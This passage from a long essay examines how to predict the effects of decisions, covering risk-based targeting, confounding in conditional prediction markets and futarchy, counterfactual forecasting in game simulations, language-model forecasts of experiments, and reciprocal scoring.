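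Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong such a preference would have to be in their five trials. They gave more weight to people at higher risk and raised the weights until targeting by risk did better than targeting by effect. Where targeting by effect worked at all, a policymaker usually had to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th, which they describe as relatively extreme. But when targeting by effect used the effects that models could estimate, targeting by risk did at least as well in the trial of grants in India and the trial on sore throats, even when everyone had equal weight.

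In these calculations, a policy is still judged by the outcomes it produces. Someone might instead believe that the people who are worst off have a right to help first, even if others would gain more. Sharma and Wilder accept that targeting by vulnerability may be more appropriate on that view. An agency that takes this view needs a good measure of how badly off people are, and could still use evidence about effects to decide what kind of help to offer.

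Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a government with several programmes could target each differently, giving cash to the households that benefit most from it and using other programmes to remove whatever prevents the poorest from benefiting. Removing these obstacles would be particularly important for groups such as migrants and ethnic minorities, who may lack the opportunities that make a cash transfer productive.

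### When risk can stand in for benefit

Predicted risk is a good guide to who would benefit most when a treatment lowers everyone's risk by about the same proportion. A treatment that cuts risk by a quarter lowers one person's risk from 40% to 30% and another's from 8% to 6%, so the person at higher risk gains five times as much. Some medical treatments may work roughly like this, but an agency needs evidence that its own programme does.

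People at high risk can also gain more under the log-odds model. If a treatment lowers everyone's log-odds of a bad outcome by 0.4, a 10% risk falls by 3.1 percentage points and a 40% risk falls by 9.1. The gain grows with baseline risk up to about 55%, then shrinks. When the bad outcome is fairly rare, as heart attacks and shootings are even in most high-risk groups, almost everyone is below 55%, so people at higher risk gain more. But in the student-aid trial, most students failed to file on time, and those at highest risk were well above 55%.

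Even when the outcome is rare, targeting by risk can fail if high-risk people are harder to reach or respond differently. The men in the Chicago trial had predicted risks well below 55%, but those on the algorithm's list showed no clear benefit, despite having higher scores than the men referred by outreach. The case for targeting by risk is therefore stronger when the people at highest risk are willing to take part and the programme addresses the cause of their risk, and weak when the programme might do harm, as the plan recommendations did.

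An agency that has already run a trial can check whether the people at highest risk gain most without estimating an effect for each person. It can use the control group to build a model of risk, divide participants into a few risk bands, and compare treated and untreated people within each band. This takes more data than estimating the average effect but much less than estimating a separate effect for every combination of characteristics. The agency should make these comparisons among people whose data it did not use to build the model. Otherwise, chance variation in the control group can make high-risk people look more responsive than they are.

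If there has been no trial and places are scarce, the agency can award some places by lottery among people at different levels of risk. If it gave places only to the people at highest risk, it would have no evidence about what the programme does for anyone else, and no untreated high-risk people to compare the participants with.

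## Can prediction markets say what a decision would cause?

An agency that has no trial to learn from could ask people who know the field for forecasts and pay those who turn out to be right. Prediction markets do this by letting traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) read a price of $0.30 as a forecast that the event has a 30% chance of happening.

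A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to make 10 cents on each contract she buys at 30 cents, so she has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 40 cents. Traders who believe the chance is lower have a reason to sell to her.

Organisers who want the information often add money of their own. They set up an automated market maker that pays each trader for improving the forecast, using a proper scoring rule. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, use a quadratic rule. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a trader who moves the forecast from p to her own belief q expects to earn

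2(q − p)²

Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects to gain 0.02 by moving the forecast from 60% to 70%. If the forecast already matched her belief, she would expect to lose 0.02 by moving it ten points away.

A prediction market contract pays traders who are right, whatever their reasons. Someone who watches a barometer and someone who understands why storms form make the same profit on the same bet, and the price doesn't show which of them set it. In early 2026, during protests in Iran, the price on one market implied a 20% chance that Ayatollah Khamenei would be out of power by February. *Mantic Monday*, a newsletter column on forecasting, found that this number helped put the protests in context. But a foreign government could not have used it to work out whether new sanctions would raise or lower that chance.

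### How accurate the prices are

In some of the clearest tests of prediction markets, four projects had traders bet on whether 104 published findings would hold up when another team repeated the study. They traded with tokens that the organisers later exchanged for money, according to *Predicting replicability*. The markets predicted 73% of the results correctly (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020, *Replication Markets*), and surveys of the participants did slightly worse. In large replication projects, between 39% and 62% of findings have held up, so always guessing the more common result would have been right at most about 62% of the time.

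Traders on commercial exchanges tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes, a pattern known as longshot bias. A contract priced at 5 cents, for example, pays off less than one time in twenty. *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, by Jon Becker, reports this bias in an analysis of 72.1 million trades, worth $18.26 billion, on the US exchange Kalshi between 2021 and 2025.

Readers who know about this calibration error can correct for it. The problem with using prices to make decisions would remain even if every price were exactly right.

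### Betting on what follows a decision

The economist Robin Hanson wanted markets to advise on decisions directly. His slides *Conditional Markets* show how to build a bet on whether war will follow if the US moves troops. Anyone can exchange $1 for two tickets, one worth $1 if the troops move and one worth $1 if they don't. They can then split the "troops move" ticket into one that pays if the troops move and war follows, and one that pays if the troops move and war doesn't follow.

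Suppose a trader swaps 20 "troops move" tickets for 100 "troops move and war" tickets. This rate of exchange implies a 20% chance of war if the troops move. If the troops stay, both kinds of ticket are worthless, so the swap makes no difference. Such trades take place in a *conditional market*, in which bets count only if the stated condition is met. A second market gives the chance of war if the troops stay, and the decision-maker compares the two prices. A set of such markets, one for each option, is a *decision market*.

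Hanson has suggested many uses for these markets. According to notes of a 2014 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, an aid organisation could use them to find out which water projects would cut deaths most, and investors could use them to see how a company's share price depends on keeping its chief executive. The most ambitious use is *futarchy*, a form of government in which voters or their representatives choose a measure of national welfare, and a policy passes if market traders expect higher welfare with it than without it.

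The objection is that a conditional price estimates P(Y | X), while a decision-maker needs P(Y | do(X)). At the invented hospital, conditional markets on a random patient's return would trade at the raw rates, 38 cents if a nurse visits and 28 cents if not, which make the visits look harmful. A trader who knew that universal visits would bring the rate down to 27.5% could not profit from that knowledge. If she sold "returns if visited" contracts at 30 cents, she would lose an average of 8 cents on each, because the bets settle on the patients nurses choose to visit.

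### An election with no effect

In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H (2015) made the objection with an imaginary US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. Voters fear that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, will attack a US city, and set up a market to learn whether the choice of president affects the risk. By assumption, it has no effect. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and in each the attack happens either under both candidates or under neither.

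| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power | 2 states, attack in 1 | 2 states, attack in 1 |
| Kim is overthrown | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |
| Chance of attack given the winner | 1/3 | 1/4 |

If someone could install either candidate, the chance of an attack would be 2/7 in both cases. But correctly priced contracts will make Clinton look more dangerous, because Kim's fate is a confounder, and in this example she wins less often in the scenarios where he falls.

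One reader objected that the problem disappears if everybody knows before the election whether Kim has fallen, because the risk would then be the same under both candidates, either one in two or zero. Anders_H replied that traders bet earlier, when they don't yet know, and that they account for what the election result will reveal.

Anders_H considered two remedies. In the first, traders would bet separately on the outcome with Kim in power and with Kim gone, and analysts would combine the prices with the adjustment formula used for the nurse visits. But ten yes-or-no confounders would produce 1,024 combinations for each candidate, and people would have to agree on which confounders to include. In the second, the government would commit to following the market, whatever else happened. Because the choice would depend only on the prices, nothing outside the market could influence both the choice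 and the outcome. He thought the second remedy would work in theory.

### The two coins

Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, argued in 2025 that prices in conditional prediction markets do not measure what a decision would cause, and used two coins to show why. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Each coin has a conditional market whose contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before the markets close, everybody learns which kind of coin B is. When they close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

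If someone had to flip a coin now, A would be slightly better. A trader might buy a contract on B for 90 cents before the news.

| Coin B turns out to be | Chance | What follows | Result for the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 59% | B's price rises and the organiser flips B | Gains 10 cents |
| Always tails | 41% | B's price falls and the organiser flips A | Gets 90 cents back |

She can't lose at any price below $1. The contract is worth so much because the organiser flips B only in cases where it lands heads. P(heads | B flipped) is close to 100%, while P(heads | do(flip B)) is 59%.

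Bolton Bailey turned the thought experiment into a real market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Traders knew the odds and still pushed coin B to about 90%, far above coin A. The gap between 90% and 100% makes sense if they thought that the wrong coin might win. Let α be the chance of that, whichever kind B is. The contract is then worth

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

which comes to 90 cents when α is about 14%.

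The high price did no harm in this version, because by the time the market closed, traders knew what B was and the prices were right. It would have misled only someone who acted on the early prices. The procedure gives heads about 84% of the time (59% from B, plus 60% of the remaining 41% from A), much better than flipping A right away.

So Dynomight changed the rules to make the bias last until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number at random from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the organiser closes the markets immediately and flips the coin with the higher market price. If it is 2, everyone learns what B is. On any other number, nothing happens. The decision is therefore as likely to come before the news about B as after it.

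Suppose this game is run 200 times with B as the higher-priced coin. In 100 runs the decision comes first, and B lands heads 59 times. In the other 100 the news comes first, and the organiser flips B only in the 59 cases where it is sure to land heads. That makes 118 heads in 159 flips, so a contract on B is worth 74 cents until the news arrives. When the decision comes first, this higher price leads the organiser to flip B, even though it is the worse coin.

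With these odds the mistake lowers the chance of heads by one percentage point, but the loss can be larger. Suppose the chance that B is the always-heads kind is only 45%. The same count gives 90 heads in 145 flips, so B's price is 62 cents, still above A's 60. The organiser would then flip B, even though its chance of heads is 45% and A's is 60%.

### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both games produce biased prices and calculates the size of the bias. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone then uses that information to decide. He calls this decision selection bias, says he has discussed it since 1999, and thinks organisers can usually avoid it.

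Decision makers can announce that they are about to decide, so that traders know no new information will emerge first. They can also let insiders trade. If board members know something about their chief executive that the public doesn't, letting them bet gets that knowledge into the price before the decision. When nobody knows the right moment to decide, decision makers can split the choice into steps, with a new market at each step and "wait" as one of the options. In the coin game, "flip B now" would be worth 59 cents and "flip A now" 60. If the decision can wait for the news, "wait" would be worth about 84 cents, and waiting would correctly be the highest-priced option.

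Hanson also doubts that the bias often changes a decision. In his essay *Decision Selection Bias*, he imagines a board that knows exactly what the share price would be with and without the chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The board dismisses the executive only when that is better, so each conditional price averages over the cases that favour that choice. Hanson had to search for a pattern in which this reverses the ranking of the two options, and after trying many others he calls the problem "rare overall". This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the patterns he tried, and nobody knows which of them real boardrooms resemble.

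Dynomight answers that the market itself produces new information. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to land heads 20% or 60% of the time, and the organiser will flip it only if the price ends above 50 cents. A trader who knows only this should value the coin at 40 cents. But she expects better-informed traders to push the price up if the coin is good and down if it is bad. If it is bad, she gets her money back, so she can safely bid more than 40 cents. The information comes from the other traders after she bids, and no outsider influences the decision.

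But the refund protects her only if her own bid doesn't push the price over 50 cents. If every trader is equally ignorant and they bid the price up to 55, the organiser flips a coin worth 40, and they each lose 15 cents on average. The bias should be largest for options that are unlikely to win without fresh news, and smaller for an option that is about to be chosen. Hanson's advice to measure prices over a short, announced period, and to pay traders extra for information just before it, also targets the time when an option is about to be chosen. It should help to the extent that traders have revealed what they know by then.

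### When traders' knowledge is the confounder

Another objection to futarchy applies even without trick coins or a badly timed decision. One critic imagines a proposal to build a huge bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would waste money, but the market's approval would suggest that traders had good news about the economy, and its rejection would suggest bad news.

For example, suppose national welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad, each is equally likely, and the statue lowers welfare by 2. Suppose also that the statue is approved in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones. Expected welfare is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 88 given approval and 60 given rejection, so the statue appears to be worth 28 points. A bailout has the reverse problem. Approving one suggests that a crisis is coming, so market prices could lead to the rejection of a bailout that would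 help.

The critic argues that even when prices alone determine the decision, traders' expectations can link approval to good times. If people with good news tend to bet through the "approve" contracts, approval becomes more likely in good times, and everyone else is right to expect it.

The argument holds only if prices leave out some of what traders know. If closing prices reflected everything that any trader knew, both contracts would rest on the same view of the economy. Their prices would differ only by the 2 points that the statue would subtract, and the market would reject the statue. Prices are most likely to leave something out when knowledge is scattered and each trader has only a rough idea, which is also when an organisation has most to gain from a market.

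A mistaken belief can also survive because nothing tests it. Suppose traders all expect approval, so "approve" contracts trade at 73 (the average of 75, less 2). They also believe that rejection would happen only in a crash, so they price "reject" contracts at 50. Approval has the higher price and is chosen every time, so the organiser refunds the "reject" bets and nobody loses money by being wrong. A trader who knew better could profit only by pushing the "reject" price above 73 and changing the decision single-handed, which takes a lot of money. Markets can therefore get stuck like this even when they make the decision, though how often real ones would is unknown.

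### Deciding at random, some of the time

Randomised trials remove confounders by leaving the choice to chance, and prediction markets can use the same method. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagines a government that promises to roll two dice and, if both show one, to choose the policy by flipping a coin. Traders bet only on what happens in that case, so the choice of policy can't carry any information about the economy.

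Adopting bad policies at random is harmful, so Hanson suggests instead rejecting at random 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. In the statue example, this would hardly help if "reject" contracts paid out on every rejection. Their price would rise only from 60 to about 61, because most rejections would still come in bad times. One of the essay's readers asked whether the bets would have to count only the random rejections. If they did, the price would be 90, compared with 88 for approval, and traders would see that the statue does harm.

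But people have little reason to research bets that seldom count, so random choice has to come with larger payouts. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) worked out how much larger in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, though they were addressing a different problem, that traders in ordinary decision markets can gain by lying.

In their example, a manager must hire one of two developers. The markets currently give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports them, the manager hires B, her correction to A's forecast is never tested, and she earns nothing. If she reports 70% for A but pretends that B's chance is 69%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and she expects to earn 0.02 under the quadratic rule. Her false forecast for B is never tested because B isn't hired.

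Chen and colleagues prove that no way of scoring forecasts can make honesty the best strategy for every trader unless each option has some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the manager will never choose, no outcome can show which of them is right. Any payment that rewards one expert for reporting honestly would therefore tempt the other to give the same report, even without believing it.

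Their solution is to give every option at least a small chance of being chosen, and to divide each score by that chance. If an option with a 5% chance is chosen, forecasts about it pay 20 times the usual amount. Since 5% × 20 = 1, a trader can expect the same reward for an accurate forecast however likely the manager is to choose that option.

Suppose the manager hires the favourite with 95% probability and the other developer with 5%. If the expert is honest, she now expects to gain 0.02 by correcting A's forecast, even though A will probably not get the job. If she lies about B, she still expects to gain 0.02 on A, but she also expects to lose 2 × 0.11² = 0.024 on B, so on average she does slightly worse than if she had said nothing.

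The same scaling removes the bias from the two coins. Suppose the higher-priced coin has a 95% chance of being flipped and the lower-priced one 5%, and traders' gains and losses are divided by the chance that their coin is flipped. A trader who buys coin B at price x then expects to gain 0.59(1 − x) if it always lands heads and lose 0.41x if it always lands tails, so the contract is worth exactly 59 cents. Someone who paid 90 cents for B when it was the lower-priced coin would usually lose nothing, but about 2% of the time the organiser would flip an always-tails coin and she would lose $18.

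### What randomness costs

The decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. In the coin game, giving the cheaper coin a 5% chance of being chosen lowers the share of heads from about 84% to 81%. For a company testing advertisements, honest forecasts may be worth that loss. A government deciding whether to send troops could hardly promise a 5% chance of acting against its own judgement, and if traders don't believe the promise, they lose the incentive to be honest.

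Lowering the probability makes bad choices rarer but payouts larger. The multiplier is 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. Chen and colleagues show that the organiser's worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Traders can also face large losses. Wang and Pfeiffer propose a version in which traders buy tickets in advance and can't lose more than they paid. A ticket on an option with a 5% chance of being chosen pays $20 if the organiser takes that option and the forecast comes true. But the organiser no longer knows the most it might have to pay out, because traders can buy any number of tickets.

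The proofs also assume that traders care only about their average winnings in the market. Someone who would profit from the decision itself, such as the developer hoping for the job, may be willing to lose money on bets.

Chen and colleagues (2014) show that a decision-maker can avoid the lottery by asking one expert to recommend an option and paying in a way that makes the expert want the same result as the decision-maker. This gives up the advantage of combining what many people know. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) keeps the crowd but changes what it forecasts. For example, a company choosing between two products might have private evidence, such as the result of a small customer test. It pays experts for predicting that result, which it can check whichever product it launches, and then launches the product that looks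 better. In simulations, the method did nearly as well as someone with all the experts' information could. It works only if the test result helps predict sales and the experts can't see it beforehand.

### Decision markets in use

In the mid-2000s Ford ran conditional markets on new car features. Employees bet on whether customers would like a feature, and a bet was to count only if Ford tested the feature in market research. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, who studied the data, found that the highest-priced contracts were priced about right and the others were priced much too high. Selection could explain this, since employees may have reasoned that Ford would test an odd idea only if it had some merit. But Ford also appears never to have shown customers some of the features, so the evidence is hard to interpret.

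Research funders have a more natural use for random choice, because they can't afford to repeat every study. A US defence research programme called SCORE wanted confidence scores for thousands of social science findings but could pay for only about 250 replications. Liu and colleagues, who ran markets for the programme, describe a rule that gives each study a 5% chance of selection and multiplies the payouts by 20. This gives traders as much reason to think about an obscure study as about a famous one.

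In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used market prices to choose most of the experiments they repeated. Traders bet on whether the findings of 41 online experiments would replicate, knowing that the team would repeat the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two drawn at random. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12. Traders could evidently tell strong studies from weak ones even when their bets determined most of the studies to be tested. But repeating a study doesn't change whether its finding is true, so the project didn't test whether a market can predict the effect of a decision.

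Manifold's users tried a game in which the choice did matter. They played rock-paper-scissors against one opponent, who fixed his move before each round. In three conditional markets, they bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and the option with the highest price became its move. Manifold won 4–3. Someone who picked moves at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is no evidence on whether the markets helped.

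Some organisations that issue crypto tokens now use futarchy to make decisions about their own money. Each proposal gets two markets in the organisation's token. Trades in one stand only if the proposal passes, and trades in the other stand only if it fails. The proposal goes ahead if the token's price is higher in the "pass" market. These organisations use the token's price as their measure of welfare, which avoids the argument over how to define welfare.

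Money in the treasury also gives people a motive to manipulate the prices. Someone who would receive $100,000 if a proposal passes could lose nearly that much by overpaying in the "pass" market and still profit. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes several ways a proposer can make "pass" trade above "fail" without creating matching value for the token's holders. These are worked examples of weaknesses, not reports of actual thefts. The post concludes that futarchy can't yet run securely without people in charge, because the defences need reviewers to screen proposals before traders bet on them.

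## Can a forecast of what would have happened be tested?

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American conservatives said Ronald Reagan had won the Cold War, while liberals said the Soviet economy would have failed anyway. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, points out in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that both claims depend on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election. Neither side had foreseen how far Soviet reforms would go, yet both felt vindicated.

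A forecast resolves when its outcome becomes known, and a proper scoring rule can score it only after that. A counterfactual forecast about a single case never resolves, because only one course of events takes place. A forecast about an option that a decision-maker rejects never resolves either, which is why conditional markets refund those bets. Without scores, nobody can reward forecasters for being careful or tell which ones to trust.

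No one can observe what would have happened, so researchers have tried rerunning artificial worlds, asking for forecasts of average effects that a trial can measure, and scoring forecasters against each other.

### Worlds that can run twice

In the late 2010s, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme called FOCUS. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, intelligence analysts often base lessons on counterfactuals. After a failure, for example, they may conclude that double-checking their assumptions would have prevented it, and if that is false, they learn the wrong lesson.

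FOCUS tested methods of counterfactual forecasting by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. One was the strategy game Civilization 5, in which players might forecast whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. Tetlock, who took part, says the game shares the features that make real history hard to understand: it is complex, early events shape later ones, and chance plays a part. In the game, unlike in real history, an organiser can check what would have happened under different circumstances.

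Chance complicates the scoring. Suppose a forecaster says that war would have had a 30% chance if the Incas had changed their government. If the organiser reruns the altered game once and war breaks out, the forecast scores badly even if 30% was right. With 100 reruns, the share that end in war will usually be within 9 percentage points of the true chance. Measuring the effect of the new government also requires reruns of the unaltered game. With 100 reruns of each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 650 reruns of each.

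Each rerun uses new random draws, so these reruns answer the interventional question. It is harder to establish what would have happened in one particular game with the same random draws, because changing a single move can alter which draws apply to later events.

IARPA says that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary of the programme includes no scores. It is therefore unclear how large the improvement was or whether it carried over to real events. Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* describes one of the funded projects, a $4.5 million effort to help analysts consider several possible paths instead of one, but reports no results.

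*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a newer project, reports results for language models forecasting events in Freeciv, a game modelled on the Civilization series. Each model read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast events between turns 90 and 270. To test forecasts of P(Y | do(X)), the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing and let the altered game continue. The change was either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold.

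They scored two forecasts from each model against the outcome of the altered game, one made without information about the change and one made with it. Comparing the two separates skill at predicting the effect of the change from skill at predicting the game in general. Each of the nine models did better on average with the information, by between 0.013 and 0.062.

A smaller check with one model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave a less encouraging result. Adding an empty condition to the question barely changed the model's Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.169). Telling it about the switch to a republic raised the score to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The model's reaction to the content of the change evidently made its forecasts worse. Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations, too small to settle how well models predict interventions.

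Anyone who uses a game to pick or train forecasters must also assume that skill in the game transfers to the real world, which Tetlock calls a "leap of faith". Knowledge of real countries can mislead people in Civilization, and knowledge of Civilization may mislead them about real countries. There is some evidence of transfer for ordinary forecasts. Across 30 language models, rankings in Freeciv correlated at 0.43 with rankings on real-world questions, and at 0.63 for the nearest Freeciv forecasts. Lee and colleagues did not make the same comparison for forecasts of interventions. Freeciv's computer opponents also follow fixed rules, unlike human rivals.

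### Forecasting the results of trials

Tetlock describes counterfactual history as an imaginary control group. A randomised trial has a real control group, so it can test a forecast of an average causal effect, though not a forecast of the effect on a particular patient. Error in the trial's estimate also affects the forecaster's score. If the estimate has a standard error of 2 points, even a forecaster who knows the true effect will miss the estimate by about 1.6 points on average.

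For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how 15 incentives and messages would affect people's effort on a simple online task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations and field did not predict which experts would forecast well. The experts were more accurate than the non-experts about the size of the effects, but no better at ranking the treatments. DellaVigna later helped set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts before a study's results are known, so that later claims to have expected the results can be checked.

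Language models can make such forecasts with little effort. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how different people would answer after reading each version of the experimental material, and used the difference in answers between versions as its forecast of the effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between the forecasts and the real results was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

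GPT-4's training data may have included the results it was asked to predict. Hewitt and colleagues checked for this using studies that were still unpublished when the training data ended, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.90. Memory of the results therefore can't explain the model's success, though its training data presumably covered many similar experiments, which human experts have also read about.

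The study has since appeared in *Nature*. In a commentary on that version, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology stresses that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation does not measure this error. Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is perfect, but the average error is 2.5 points, the same as if the model had predicted no effect for every message. A campaign could safely use the model to choose the best message, but not to decide whether any of them is worth the cost. If the exaggeration is stable, halving the forecasts would fix it. Averaging GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was also more accurate than using either alone.

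The *Nature* version also covers 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these, though about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies may be the more relevant test for a decision-maker, who usually chooses among several ways of achieving one goal.

Other tests of GPT-4 gave similar results. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts with the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. It was only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may do considerably better.

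*The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 took the place of the participants in reruns of 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. An agency deciding whom to help needs to know about interactions, because they show who gains more. The paper also cites a study in which language models predicted the outcomes of 276 economic field experiments with about 78% accuracy. Those experiments came from well-known published research, so the models may have already seen many of the answers.

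A developer can also train a model specifically for this task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from 210 experiments and found that the models became better at predicting people's responses in studies left out of the training. As newer models are trained on more of the published literature, such tests will increasingly depend on studies whose results are not yet public.

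Most of this evidence concerns how a text changes people's survey answers soon afterwards. Forecasting how a new law would affect employment over five years is a different task, and researchers can rarely check such forecasts with a trial.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

For questions that allow neither a simulation nor a trial, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The organiser never needs to know the true answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both teams to choose.

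Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can agree on an answer that took little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who gave a different answer would lose the prize. But if everybody knows that one of the three always does the careful modelling, and that it leads to 500 million, the other two can win only by doing it too.

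Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares somewhat about the truth as well as the prize. If α is the weight she puts on the truth and π the weight on matching the others, her best forecast is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

When she has no reason to think the others are biased, the two estimates are the same and she reports what she believes. But suppose she thinks a policy would save 10,000 lives and knows that the others rely on a flawed study that puts the number at 30,000. With α = 1 and π = 3, she reports 25,000, and a bigger prize would move her report closer to 30,000.

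The proposed remedy is large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the person who finds the flaw must persuade enough teammates to move the median. If nobody on either team finds it, both medians will be near 30,000 and everyone will earn a high score for a wrong answer.

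To see whether the method motivates people to be accurate, Karger and colleagues tested it on questions whose answers would become known. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases, temperatures and the price of oil. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters" (people who had excelled in an earlier tournament). The third entered a prize draw in which their forecasts didn't affect their chance of winning.

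| What determined the prize | People | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw | 433 | −0.34 |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Accuracy (the superforecasters themselves) | 17 | −0.87 |

Rewarding agreement worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, and better than rewarding neither. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, it worked slightly less well than rewarding accuracy.

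The superforecasters in this test were competing to be accurate, so the participants who tried to match them were predicting forecasts tied to real outcomes. When two teams forecast a counterfactual, each tries to match the other, and there is no observed outcome to tie either team's forecast to reality. The test also used ordinary events, so it doesn't show whether the method produces accurate forecasts of causal effects.

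Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring on real policy questions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US Covid deaths with and without each of 13 policies. The researchers asked them to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Without this instruction, forecasters might have taken a mask mandate as a sign of a severe epidemic, which is the same confounding that affects conditional markets.

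The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year. They expected the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize.

The teams may have agreed because their judgement was good, or because they relied on the same news stories and epidemiological models. Their forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, while the actual number was just under 379,000, a gap more than twice the largest policy effect they predicted. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the total had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Errors in the total partly cancel when one forecast is subtracted from another to estimate a policy's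 effect. But if a policy prevents a fixed share of deaths, forecasters who expect too few deaths will also underestimate how many lives it saves.

Later research partly supports the teams' policy ranking. Studies consistently found that banning only large gatherings did relatively little, and they found weak evidence that contact tracing worked. The teams had ranked both policies low. But several studies also found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. They may be right, but their reply also shows how hard it is to check such a forecast afterwards.

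Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the same method for questions about threats to humanity's survival, where forecasters would have even less feedback to reveal a shared mistake.

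### Whether skill at one carries over to the other

Reciprocal scoring relies on people with good records of forecasting events to estimate causal effects. Tetlock found that the best forecasters of world events score well on tests of abstract reasoning and treat their beliefs as hypotheses to test, which should help with causal questions too. But someone can also earn an excellent record by extending trends and looking up how often similar events have happened, without knowing what any action would change.

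There is little evidence on whether people who forecast events well also forecast causal effects well. None of the studies above scored the same people on both. DellaVigna and Pope found that people who forecast some treatments well tended to do better on others, but those questions were all about treatment effects. The superforecasters' policy estimates never resolved, so they could not be scored. Lee and colleagues gave nine language models both kinds of question, but with only two interventions.

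Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by asking several hundred people to forecast both ordinary events and the results of unpublished trials, then checking whether the same people did well on both. Until someone does this, a strong record on elections and oil prices is only weak evidence that a forecaster can predict what a policy would do. When an interviewer asked Tetlock whether to consult superforecasters about how an election result would change the risk of war, he thought it possible in principle but did not recommend it with the forecasting teams that existed at the time.

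## Does good enough prediction eventually require causal knowledge?

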